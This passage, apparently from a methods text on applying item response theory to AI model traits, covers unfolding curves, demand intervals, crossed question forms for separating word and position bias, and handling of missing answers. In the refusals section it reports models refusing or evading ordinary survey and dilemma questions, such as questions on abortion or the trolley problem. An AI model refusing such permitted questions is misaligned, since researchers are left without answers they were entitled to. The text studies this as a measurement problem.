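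The floor c and ceiling d are poorly suited to modeling a respondent's habit of answering yes or no regardless of content, because they are item parameters and take the same values for every respondent. Meyer and colleagues found that this habit varies between models in both size and direction, so a 3PL fitted to attitude items would overcorrect some models and undercorrect others. A separate bias term for each respondent, estimated from items keyed in both directions, suits the problem better.

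The remaining option is to add traits. The derivation carries over directly, with distances in a plane instead of along a line, and for two traits gives

P(1) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k),

where k is a constant for the item. A high position on one trait can make up for a low position on the other. Such a model could separate Ron Paul's views on military engagement from his views on taxes. It is harder to pin down, though, because the analyst can rotate the axes without changing any predicted probability. Clinton and colleagues note that two dimensions require fixing the positions of three legislators, six numbers in all, against two numbers for a single line. The rotation also means that the second axis has no obvious name.

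Gerrish and Blei avoid unnamed axes by giving each legislator one main position and letting it shift on each issue, with the issues taken from the text of the bills. On a bill recognising the AmeriCorps service programme, the one-dimensional model got 31 of 408 votes wrong. When legislators could have a separate position on social services, it got only one wrong. A tester of AI models could do the same with deference by letting each model's position shift between medical and historical claims, for example. Such shifts always improve the fit to the answers used in the fitting, so the tester has to check that the improvement holds on answers left out of it.

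### Moderate statements

None of these additions helps when models at both ends of the scale give the same answer. One such agree/disagree item is "When a user and an assistant disagree about a fact, each should give some ground." A model that always defers to the user should disagree because "some ground" is too little for the assistant to give, and a model that never defers should disagree because it is too much. Only models in between should agree.

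A rising curve can't represent an item that gets a yes from models in the middle of the scale and a no from models at both ends. If the panel has equally many models at each end, the estimated discrimination is near zero and the item looks useless. If one end has more models, the curve slopes down towards that end, and the no answers from the few models at the other end look unexpected, which pulls those models' estimates towards the middle. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) describes the same pattern among Supreme Court justices, where a liberal and a conservative may dissent from the same decision for contradictory reasons.

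Unfolding models are built for items that a respondent may disagree with because their own position is either below or above the item's. Clyde Coombs proposed the idea in 1950, and David Andrich applied a probabilistic version to attitudes in 1988. The version psychologists use most today is the generalized graded unfolding model, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin published in 2000. Lei and Rodriguez (2023) explain in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* that this model treats disagreement "from below" and "from above" as two different hidden answers and adds their probabilities to get the probability of the observed disagreement.

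Lei and Rodriguez wanted a version that follows from distances, as the 2PL does. They give each vote three positions: one for yes, at ψ₂, and one for no on either side of it, at ψ₁ and ψ₃. In a legislature, the lower no might be the status quo and the upper no a bolder policy than the one proposed. With squared distances and extreme-value errors, Lei and Rodriguez (2024), in *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data*, obtain

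P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α₁(θ − δ₁)) + e^(−α₂(θ − δ₂))),

where α₁ = 2(ψ₂ − ψ₁), α₂ = 2(ψ₂ − ψ₃), and δ₁ and δ₂ are the midpoints between the yes position and each no position. Put yes at 0 and the two no positions at −1.5 and 1.5. The chance of a yes is then 0.83 at θ = 0, 0.32 at θ = 1 or −1, and 0.02 at θ = 2 or −2. If the upper no moves off to infinity, its term vanishes and the 2PL is left, so the analyst can let the data decide for each vote whether the curve turns down.

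The choice of curve makes a large difference for the US House of 2019–2020. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, the Democrats known as the "Squad", often voted against their own leadership's bills for not going far enough, which put them on the same side as the most conservative Republicans. The standard ideal-point model ranked them as centrists. In their 2023 paper, Lei and Rodriguez found that both unfolding models they tried ranked the four among the most liberal Democrats, which matches their campaign positions.

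Their unfolding model also fitted the votes better than the standard one in every House from 1987 to 2022, after a penalty for its extra complexity. But in 1993–1994 the two models gave almost the same ranking. The choice of curve matters only where the two ends of the scale often vote together against the middle. Even there, as Lei and Rodriguez point out in the 2024 paper, an odd vote may reflect an occasional large shock instead of a different principle. Outside knowledge of the Squad's politics settles where they belong on the scale. We have no such knowledge for most traits of AI models, and a better fit alone would be weak grounds for moving an AI model from the middle of a scale to its end.

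A tester can usually avoid the problem by writing items that offer a choice between two stated positions, which lead to a rising curve, as the derivation showed. A no to a single moderate statement is ambiguous because it can come from either end of the scale. Moderate statements also make a model that tends to say yes look moderate, because it agrees with all of them. A tester who needs such statements should also include their denials, which models at both ends of the scale ought to accept and models in the middle ought to reject.

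### A curve for too little and too much

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues designed their alternative to the 2PL for items on which a 1 means success, unlike those of the invented test. They give each such item a demand interval, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, within which a respondent is likely to succeed. Their curve, the 2x2PL, multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one:

P(1) = A σ(a(θ − b_l)) σ(a(b_u − θ)).

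The factor A should not be fixed at 1, because the product would then never reach 1, and its peak would be lower for narrower intervals. Suppose a system has a bias between red and blue and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes the system choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red does. The interval is narrower in the $101 case, but a system with a suitable bias should succeed every time in both cases.

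They therefore set A = 1/σ(ar)², where r is half the width of the interval, which makes the peak exactly 1. This creates a new problem for narrow intervals. With a = 1 and an interval from 0 to 1, the chance of success at the limits would be 0.94, although a limit, like a cut-point, should mark an even chance. So they replace a, in A as well as in the two logistic curves, with a steeper slope,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1,

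which brings the chance at those limits down to 0.52. With a = 1, it lies between 0.50 and 0.57 for every width. When the upper limit goes to infinity, a′ goes back to a, A goes to 1 and the falling curve goes to 1, which leaves the 2PL with b = b_l.

One of their items on risk aversion offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2 per cent chance of $515. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so the $500 is the right choice. Positive values of θ mean risk aversion. The item's interval runs from −1 to 3, so its half-width r is 2. With a = 1, a′ is e^0.5, or 1.65, σ(a′r) is 0.964, and A is 1.075.

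| θ | Rising curve | Falling curve | Chance of choosing $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.161 | 1.000 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.839 | 0.993 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.161 | 0.17 |

The lower half of the table makes no sense for this item. The $500 is both certain and the best option, so even the most risk-averse respondent would take it. The upper limit is 3 only because the rating scale stops there, but the formula treats it as a real limit and gives a respondent at θ = 3 only an even chance of taking the $500. With an infinite upper limit, that probability would be 0.98.

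The peak of exactly 1 is also a problem because it doesn't allow for mistakes. If a model at θ = 1 picks the $400 once by mistake, that choice has probability 0 under the curve, so the estimate of θ has to move away from 1. A ceiling slightly below 1, as in the 4PL, would prevent this.

### Shifting models on purpose

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether the curve recovers a known propensity by using system prompts to shift the propensities of twelve models. Ten were open-weight models from six families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024. The researchers wrote seven prompts for target levels from −3 to +3. For risk, they instructed models to show an "absolute and unconditional" preference for certainty at +3 and no systematic preference at 0. In an eighth condition, the models had no system prompt.

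The models answered 1,412 three-option items on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, sociability versus introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to speak confidently about things one knows nothing about. In each item, two options suit respondents biased in opposite directions. The third, which a strongly biased respondent should never pick, keeps random answers from scoring well.

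In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the prompted level and the estimated θ was at least 0.9. A high correlation means that the estimates tend to rise with the prompted level, but not that they rise by the right amount. For Llama 3.2 on ultracrepidarianism, the correlation was 0.95, but the estimates went only from −1.64 to −0.18 as the prompted level went from −3 to +3.

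Some of the apparent failures may come from the response curve. GPT-4o's correlation on introversion was only 0.60, which the paper attributes to resistance to the prompts. But the low correlation is due entirely to the most introverted prompt, where the estimate was 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, so the answers hardly constrained it. Over the other six prompts, the correlation is 0.99. Two other models, when told to be as introverted as possible, got estimates of 2.74 and 3.16, close to the most sociable end, with small standard errors. This is possibly because a hill-shaped curve predicts failure on both sides of the interval, so a model that fails most items can fit either end.

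The test is also somewhat circular, because the prompts, the items and the intervals all describe the same seven levels in similar terms. The strong risk-aversion prompt even includes an instruction to prefer the safe option unless the risky one is worth more than twice as much. Success shows that the items and the curve can detect a bias that the model was told to have. It is much weaker evidence that the unprompted scores are accurate, and those are the scores most users want. Llama 3.2 had an unprompted risk score of −2.79, far more risk-seeking than the −0.27 it got when told to take every risk, so the unprompted score is hard to believe as a measure of its default behaviour.

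Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half of the questions could not be answered from the passage. For nine models, each prompted to three levels of ultracrepidarianism, they trained a random forest to predict which questions the model would get right. Its inputs were ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, either alone or with the question's propensity intervals.

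They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70. On six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, the propensity intervals made no clear difference when the training data included questions from all six. When the forest predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, adding the intervals raised AUROC by 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of twelve models.

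These gains are small but fairly consistent, and they support using an interval. Replacing each interval with its midpoint made predictions on the 360 questions worse. A midpoint of 0 can belong to a question that only an unbiased model gets right or to one on which bias makes no difference, and only the width distinguishes them. The forest's inputs were the questions' intervals, not the model's estimated θ, so the experiment shows that the intervals contain useful information about the questions but does not directly show that a score from one test predicts how the model behaves on another.

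### Item positions from an AI annotator

GPT-4.1 set the intervals by reading each item with a rubric describing the seven levels and judging at which levels a respondent would still choose correctly. Because this involves no panel of respondents, the zero point doesn't shift with the panel, and 0 on the rubric means unbiased whatever other models exist. A tester can also score a single model on new items immediately. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023) uses a language model only to label the stances in people's writing, and still estimates the item parameters from how those people differ.

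The annotator's mistakes directly affect the score. If the annotator places every limit one level too high, every θ will also be one level too high. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this because its formula treats the limits as known. An error of one level is large here, since 42 of the 48 unprompted scores lay between −1 and 1.

A larger set of items gives some idea of how far such ratings can be trusted. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released a battery of 8,376 items covering 28 propensities. GPT-4o wrote each item to fit an intended interval, and GPT-5.1 then rated it without seeing that interval. The rated interval matched the intended one exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2 per cent. Among the propensities with the most items, 420 each, exact matches ranged from 6.2 per cent for psychopathy to 62.1 per cent for cooperativeness.

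The rater's errors were systematic, so more items won't average them out. For items meant to run from −3 to 0, the rater gave the exact interval in only 8.8 per cent of cases and tended to extend it past 0. If it records +1 as the upper limit of such an item, a failure would be taken as evidence of a bias beyond +1 when it is only evidence of a bias beyond 0, so mild biases would look stronger than they are.

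Every intended interval in the battery also starts at −3 or ends at +3, so each item has only one limit that matters and doesn't need a two-sided curve. An ordinary 2PL would be enough, with the annotated limit as the cut-point and negative discrimination for items that a high θ makes harder. It would avoid the false drop at the end of the scale.

Romero and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for the right intervals, and that their comparison tests only whether the materials are consistent with each other. Answers from a panel of models would be an independent check. If the cut-points estimated from those answers were in a different order from the annotated ones, either the annotator had misjudged the items or the models were responding to something the rubric leaves out.

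## Asking each item in several forms

The 2PL gives each item a single cut-point regardless of wording, but with a language model, each form of an item can have a different one. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a case where you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A language model can answer no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also answer no when asked whether you should stay on it.

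Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared this tendency in people and in four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to 404 Media, reversing the question on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum shifted people's judgements by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Most of the models leaned towards "no". The bias probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, since the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had it but the version without that training did not, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. That comparison covers only one model family.

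### Separating the word from its position

A model may reply "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" because it rejects the action, because it tends to say "no", or because it tends to pick the option printed last. Huang separates these explanations by crossing the forms, which means asking the same item with every combination of question and the order in which the options are printed.

The table shows one model's answers to four forms of an invented dilemma about whether an official should break a rule to save more lives.

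| Form | Chance of "yes" | Chance of backing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? Yes or no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Do you oppose? Yes or no | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Do you approve? No or yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Do you oppose? No or yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A tester who used only the top form would conclude that the model is against the action. Let p₊ be the chance of backing the action when that takes a yes, and p₋ the chance when it takes a no. For two forms that differ only in the verb,

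stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and bias = p₊ − p₋.

As with forward and reverse keying, taking the sum cancels the pull, and taking the difference cancels the stance. With "yes" printed first, the stance is 0.30 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.20 and the bias is −0.60. With "no" first, the stance is still 0.20, but the bias is −0.20. On a scale from −1 to 1, a stance of 0.20 means the model mildly favours the action.

The bias is the word pull plus the position pull when "yes" comes first, and the word pull minus the position pull when "no" comes first. Half the sum of the two biases is the word pull, −0.40, and half their difference is the position pull, −0.20. The minus signs mean that the model is biased towards the word "no" and towards the option printed last.

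A model that always gives the same answer scores in the middle, as it would on a test with balanced keying, so a tester should report the bias as well as the stance. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 draws on one dilemma, although B stood for one course of action in half of them and the opposite course in the other half, so its average was exactly 0.50. Across 18 dilemmas, it gave the same majority letter in both arrangements 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent expected by chance from an indifferent model.

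### Replacing yes and no with letters

The word pull of −0.40 could still mean either that the model tends to choose the word "no" or that it tends to avoid affirmative verdicts, whatever word expresses them. To find out which, Huang replaces the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". Combining the two verbs, the two ways of assigning the letters and the two print orders gives eight forms.

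If only the word mattered, the model in the example would give the affirmative answer 60 per cent of the time to "approve" and 40 per cent to "oppose", for an average of 50 per cent. If it avoided affirmative verdicts, the figures would be 40 and 20 per cent, for an average of 30 per cent. Huang calls a tendency to favour or avoid affirmative verdicts "verdict attachment" and measures it from −1 to 1 by doubling the average and subtracting 1, which gives 0 in the first case and −0.40 in the second. The stance is the difference between the rates for the two verbs, which is 0.20 in both cases.

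Models favor some letters over others regardless of which answer they stand for, so each letter has to stand for yes in half the forms. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered moral answers. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, told models that the order and labels were random, but the biases remained.

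A tester who only wants to measure a model's stance can use fewer forms. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks which of two situations is morally worse and presents each pair in both orders. Swapping the situations changes both their positions and their numbers, so biases toward a position or a number cancel out, but the design can't separate the two biases.

One objection is that "approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites, so an undecided respondent could honestly say no to both. Huang's best reply is that the pull towards "no" largely disappears when arbitrary labels replace "yes" and "no" and the verbs stay the same. A respondent who honestly meant "neither" should still reject both under the new labels. Huang also compares two models that are close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, and only one of them has a strong pull towards a particular answer word.

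### What the crossed forms showed

Huang applied the design to 20 established moral dilemmas, including ones about assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others. In each, one action has the better overall result and the other follows a moral rule. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered the dilemmas in 23 configurations, which differ in how much reasoning the model may do before answering. The study took 1.35 million calls. The main analysis uses 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

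The table shows seven of the configurations. The total is the bias when "yes" is printed first, and it equals the word pull plus the position pull, apart from rounding.

| Configuration | Total | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
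| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to almost everything. It was 91 percentage points less likely to back a course of action when doing so required answering "yes" rather than "no". When the answers were letters instead, it had no clear lean against affirmative verdicts, so its bias was toward the word "no" and the option listed last. The size of the 91-point gap is less certain, because Huang's program could read every answer in only 43 per cent of the planned sets of forms for this configuration.

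GPT-5.6-Luna's total bias is close to zero, so it would pass a check that only reverses the question. But when the answers were labelled with letters, it gave the affirmative answer about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a consistent model. It also leaned towards affirmative verdicts with four other pairs of labels and at all three reasoning levels, with the lean ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

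Luna's +0.42 describes how it answers approve/oppose questions with substitute labels, and does not by itself show a general tendency to affirm. In an experiment reported in his supplement, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from about +0.4 to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and its word pull went from −0.03 to −0.29. A general tendency to affirm could still exist if an opposite pull hid it in the yes/no forms. If the pulls simply add up, Luna would need a pull against the word "yes" of about −0.45, which seems unlikely because it leaned towards "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not". A tester should reverse items in more than one way before treating such a pull as a property of the model.

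Most of the significant biases are not chance findings. If no model had any bias, about 14 of the 276 estimates would still look significant, but 139 were significant. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one significant bias larger than 0.05.

More calls make the estimates for these 18 dilemmas more precise, but a different 18 might give different averages. Huang therefore computes the margins of error by resampling whole dilemmas. In a simulation, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 90 per cent of the time. The dilemmas are also well known and may have appeared in the models' training data.

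### Why bias is largest near a tie

The same pull can have a large effect on one dilemma and almost none on another. Huang describes this with a logistic curve for each pair of forms:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s).

Here θ is the model's stance on one dilemma, estimated from separate ratings, so it corresponds to θ − b in the 2PL. The offset m is how far the form moves the cut-point. The width s sets how gradually the answer changes as the stance passes the cut-point, so 1/s corresponds to discrimination.

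Suppose m and s are both 0.2. At a stance of 0, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a bias of 0.46. At 0.4 they are 0.95 and 0.73, a bias of 0.22, and at 0.8 they are 0.99 and 0.95, a bias of 0.04. The bias shrinks even though the offset stays the same, because a model with a firm view usually gives the same answer in both forms.

This complicates trait measurement, because the items near a respondent's position are the most useful for locating it. In the invented deference test, all 20 cut-points sit at the model's position. If the tester asked every item in a form that lowered its cut-point by 0.5, the model would defer on 13.6 items on average instead of 10, and its estimated θ would be 0.5 instead of 0.

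A small measured bias can therefore have several causes, and Huang's panel has an example of each:

- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a pull should show, and its estimated word offset was still only −0.03. This is good evidence of robustness to the words, though the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.09 and the model did have a verdict attachment of +0.22.
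- Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. The fitted curves suggest sizeable pulls towards "no" and towards the first option, which its firm views hid on the other 15. This is saturation.
- Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched from one answer to the other so abruptly (s = 0.03) that the dilemmas say little about m. More dilemmas near its tie would be needed to settle the matter.

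Huang tested the curve by predicting the biases of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas. The predicted average word pull was −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. For position, the predicted average was −0.37 and the observed average was −0.32. Reusing the averages from the old dilemmas would have been less accurate for word pull but more accurate for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The curve explains why bias varies with stance, but it can't correct the answer to a single item.

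### Ratings and free text

Huang estimated stances without yes/no answers by asking models to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The 24 rating forms varied the scale (0–10 or 0–100), its direction, the wording and which of the two courses the model rated. Huang converted the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then calculated the stance as the average rating of one course minus that of the other. If breaking the rule averages 0.7 and keeping it averages 0.5, the stance is 0.2.

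These stances had a typical spread of 0.14 across equivalent forms, and no configuration exceeded 0.21. These spreads are far smaller than the worst yes/no biases, but rating questions still need to be asked in several forms. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scales of survey questions and found that average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each model may also use the rating scale in its own way, so a stance of 0.3 from one model may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Researchers can use ratings to check a model's yes/no answers against its own views, but not to place different models on a common scale.

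In Huang's other alternative, the model states its decision in its own words and a second model records which course it chose. Across 21 configurations, the models committed to a course in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies. When two models from different families recorded the decisions, they agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to a course at all, and a human check of 120 difficult cases also found that judgement to be the weak point.

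High agreement between transcribers shows that the decisions were easy to read, but it doesn't show that the model would make them again under another wording. Better evidence is that the free-text stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings and correlated equally well with the crossed yes/no forms. The three methods have different weaknesses, yet they put the dilemmas in much the same order. Still, a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unshared.

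Order effects persist in free-text answers if the prompt still lists the options. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its answer in free text, and towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. A correction estimated in one format can therefore worsen results in another.

### More forms or more repeats

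Repeating a question word for word reduces random noise but not the effect of the wording. Suppose a model has no stance on an item, but the form of the question shifts its answers toward yes by m = 0.3, with s = 0.1. The model supports the action 95 per cent of the time when yes means support, and 5 per cent of the time when no means support. Two answers to the same form agree 91 per cent of the time, while two answers to opposite forms agree only 9 per cent of the time. The high agreement between repeats comes entirely from the bias, and could reach 100 per cent at temperature zero.

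In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from an international values survey. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all ten repeats. But across system prompts with different tones and identities, its answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

For each model and question, they added the spread across repeats to the spread across prompts and divided the sum by the spread between models. The result exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so a single answer is often not enough to distinguish a model from the panel average. This is a strict test, because some prompts were friendly and others combative, and a change of tone may change the respondent as well as the form of the question. Averaging over many prompts would also reduce the noise.

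A simple formula helps to divide a fixed number of calls. If a tester draws F forms from a large pool of equivalent ones and asks each R times, the error variance for one item is

V(form)/F + V(repeat)/(F × R).

Suppose V(form) is 4, V(repeat) is 1, and the budget is 16 calls. Asking one form 16 times gives an error variance of 4.06, asking four forms four times each gives 1.06, and asking 16 forms once each gives 0.31. In Huang's ratings, which had four or five repeats per form, differences between forms made up about 90 per cent of the variance across forms in the median configuration, and noise between repeats made up about 10 per cent. Even at temperature 1, 40 per cent of the repeated questions got the same answer every time.

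For most trait tests, the four yes/no forms are a sensible minimum. The eight letter forms are worth adding when the tester needs to know about verdict attachment. Using a few wordings guards against the quirks of any one phrase, and two repeats of each form are enough to check the noise. For the 20 invented items, four forms with two repeats take 160 calls, and adding the eight letter forms raises this to 480. The test still has only 20 items, because the forms of an item are not independent evidence about the trait.

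### Reasoning settings and fresh conversations

Reasoning before answering often reduces bias, but not every kind. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's total from −0.91 to −0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position pull but did not change the word pull. GPT-5.4-mini's total rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

A tester should therefore treat each reasoning setting as a separate respondent and record how much the model reasoned. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning on 96.5 per cent of calls, so the "low" and "none" settings would have been nearly identical conditions.

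The software used to send the questions also affects the answers. Won and colleagues first tested Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's command-line client. When they sent the questions directly to Anthropic's API, the share of dilemmas on which the model stuck to one letter fell from 61 to 39 per cent, and to 22 per cent with reasoning. Huang intercepted what such a client sends and found that a conversation can contain a system prompt of 17,766 characters about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools, even when it looks empty to the tester.

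Each form of an item needs its own fresh conversation. Otherwise the model may match its earlier answers, which would hide the inconsistency that crossed forms are meant to reveal. Long questionnaires can also lead to missing answers. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models had between 14 and 35 per cent of their answers missing, and for four of them, once an answer was missing, later ones tended to be missing too.

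### Refusals and missing answers

If a model stops halfway through a questionnaire because it runs out of space, the gaps have little to do with its views. Statisticians call answers "missing completely at random" when the chance of a gap is unrelated to any answer, and an analyst can then ignore the gaps. Safety refusals on trait tests usually don't fit this category, because models refuse particular items, although *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) includes them in it alongside slow connections and rate limits.

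In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and these are among the most revealing items in a test of cultural values. People also skip sensitive questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used a European survey in which respondents most often declined to give their position on the left–right scale and to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. At least one model refused each of these questions completely, so the paper left both out of its main analysis.

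Refusals can also depend on the wording. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, said yes 99.2 per cent of the time. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, compared different wordings. With the original wording, GPT-4o said yes 14 per cent of the time and no 17 per cent of the time, and it refused or evaded the question the rest of the time.

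Counting refusals as "no" puts GPT-4o's support for pulling the lever at 14 per cent, while dropping them gives 14 of 31 answers, or 45 per cent. When the prompt described the situation in full instead of naming the trolley problem, GPT-4o said yes every time. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99 per cent of the time. Both figures are far higher than either estimate. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the phrase "Should I", but the prompt with the full description also used that phrase and got an answer every time, so the cause remains unclear.

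A tester can also insist on an answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed each refusal with a standard request to choose an option. This supplies the missing answer, but the refusal and some added pressure make it a different form of the item, so the tester should record the new answer separately. Offering "unknown" as an option is cleaner, provided its position also varies. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a model abstained on 92.6 per cent of items when "unknown" came first and on just over 95 per cent when it came later.

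Some answers go missing only because a program can't read them. Huang's strict program read 65 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's yes/no answers at maximum reasoning. All but one of the 2,400 it couldn't read were clear, with the "yes" or "no" in bold and followed by a full stop. The program read more answers on dilemmas where the model had a firm stance, so dropping those it couldn't read would have removed many of the close dilemmas, where bias is easiest to see. Huang reports the results with and without the recovered answers.

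Dropping whole respondents is even riskier. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) keeps only models that gave a valid answer to every item of a questionnaire. If cautious models refuse more often, this selection will leave too few of them in the panel.

A tester can limit the problems refusals cause by reporting the refusal rate for each item and form, then scoring the refusals first as all 0 and then as all 1. Suppose the model in the invented test refuses six of the 20 items and sides with the user on seven of the other 14. Ignoring the refusals gives an estimated θ of 0. Scoring them as 0 gives a total of 7 and an estimate of −0.41, and scoring them as 1 gives a total of 13 and an estimate of 0.41. A conclusion that holds across that whole range doesn't depend on how the refusals are scored.

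## Fitting the model to few respondents and many items

The calculations for the invented test treated every item's a and b as known. With real items, a tester has to estimate them from the answers of a panel of models, which is called calibration. The standard methods come from school exams, in which thousands of pupils answer a few dozen questions. AI panels usually have only tens or hundreds of models and often thousands of items, so the tester has plenty of data on each model but little on each item.

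### Fixing the zero, the unit and the direction

Besides having no natural zero or unit, the scale has no natural direction. Suppose models X and Y answer one of the invented items. These three sets of parameters give exactly the same predictions:

| Scale | θ of X | θ of Y | b | a | Chance of a 1, X | Chance of a 1, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Shifted and stretched | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
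| Reversed | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

All the rows fit any data equally well. In general, the fit stays the same if a tester picks any number m and any nonzero s, replaces θ with (θ − m)/s and b with (b − m)/s, and multiplies a by s. The second row uses m = −5 and s = 0.1. The third uses m = 0 and s = −1, so a high score there means correcting the user.

The usual remedy is to give θ a standard normal prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This puts zero near the panel's average and makes one unit roughly the panel's standard deviation. Requiring every a to be positive fixes the direction. *Item-response theory models*, in the user's guide to the Bayesian statistics program Stan, does both.

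On a trait test, requiring every a to be positive can hide the fact that the models in the panel differ only in how readily they say yes. In that case, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items need discriminations of opposite sign. Software that forbids negative values will fit one group of items and set a close to zero on the other. If the tester then drops the "weak" items, the remaining items will all be keyed in the same direction. Fitting the model once with the sign fixed on only one item would reveal the problem.

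Anchors tie the scale to particular items or models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fixes either the averages of the item parameters or the mean and spread of a reference group of models. Truong and Koyejo ask whether to fix a single model, such as GPT-4 at 0, or to centre all the models. With centring, adding a model shifts every score. Fixing one model avoids this, but any error in that model's estimate then affects all the others, and a second anchor is needed to set the scale's unit. A tester can also score new models with the old item parameters, which is sound only if the items work the same way for new models as for old ones.

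### Marginal maximum likelihood

One way to calibrate a test is to find the θ, a and b values that together make the whole table of answers most probable. On short tests this joint method overestimates discrimination, because each θ is estimated from only a few answers. Adding respondents doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown θ.

Marginal maximum likelihood does not estimate individual respondents' positions at this stage and assumes only that they follow some distribution, usually a standard normal one. Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, works through the method with 1,000 people's answers to five questions from a US law school admission test. The example approximates the normal distribution with ten points between −4 and 4, each weighted by how common that position is.

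1. Start with a guess for every item, here a = 1 and b = 0.
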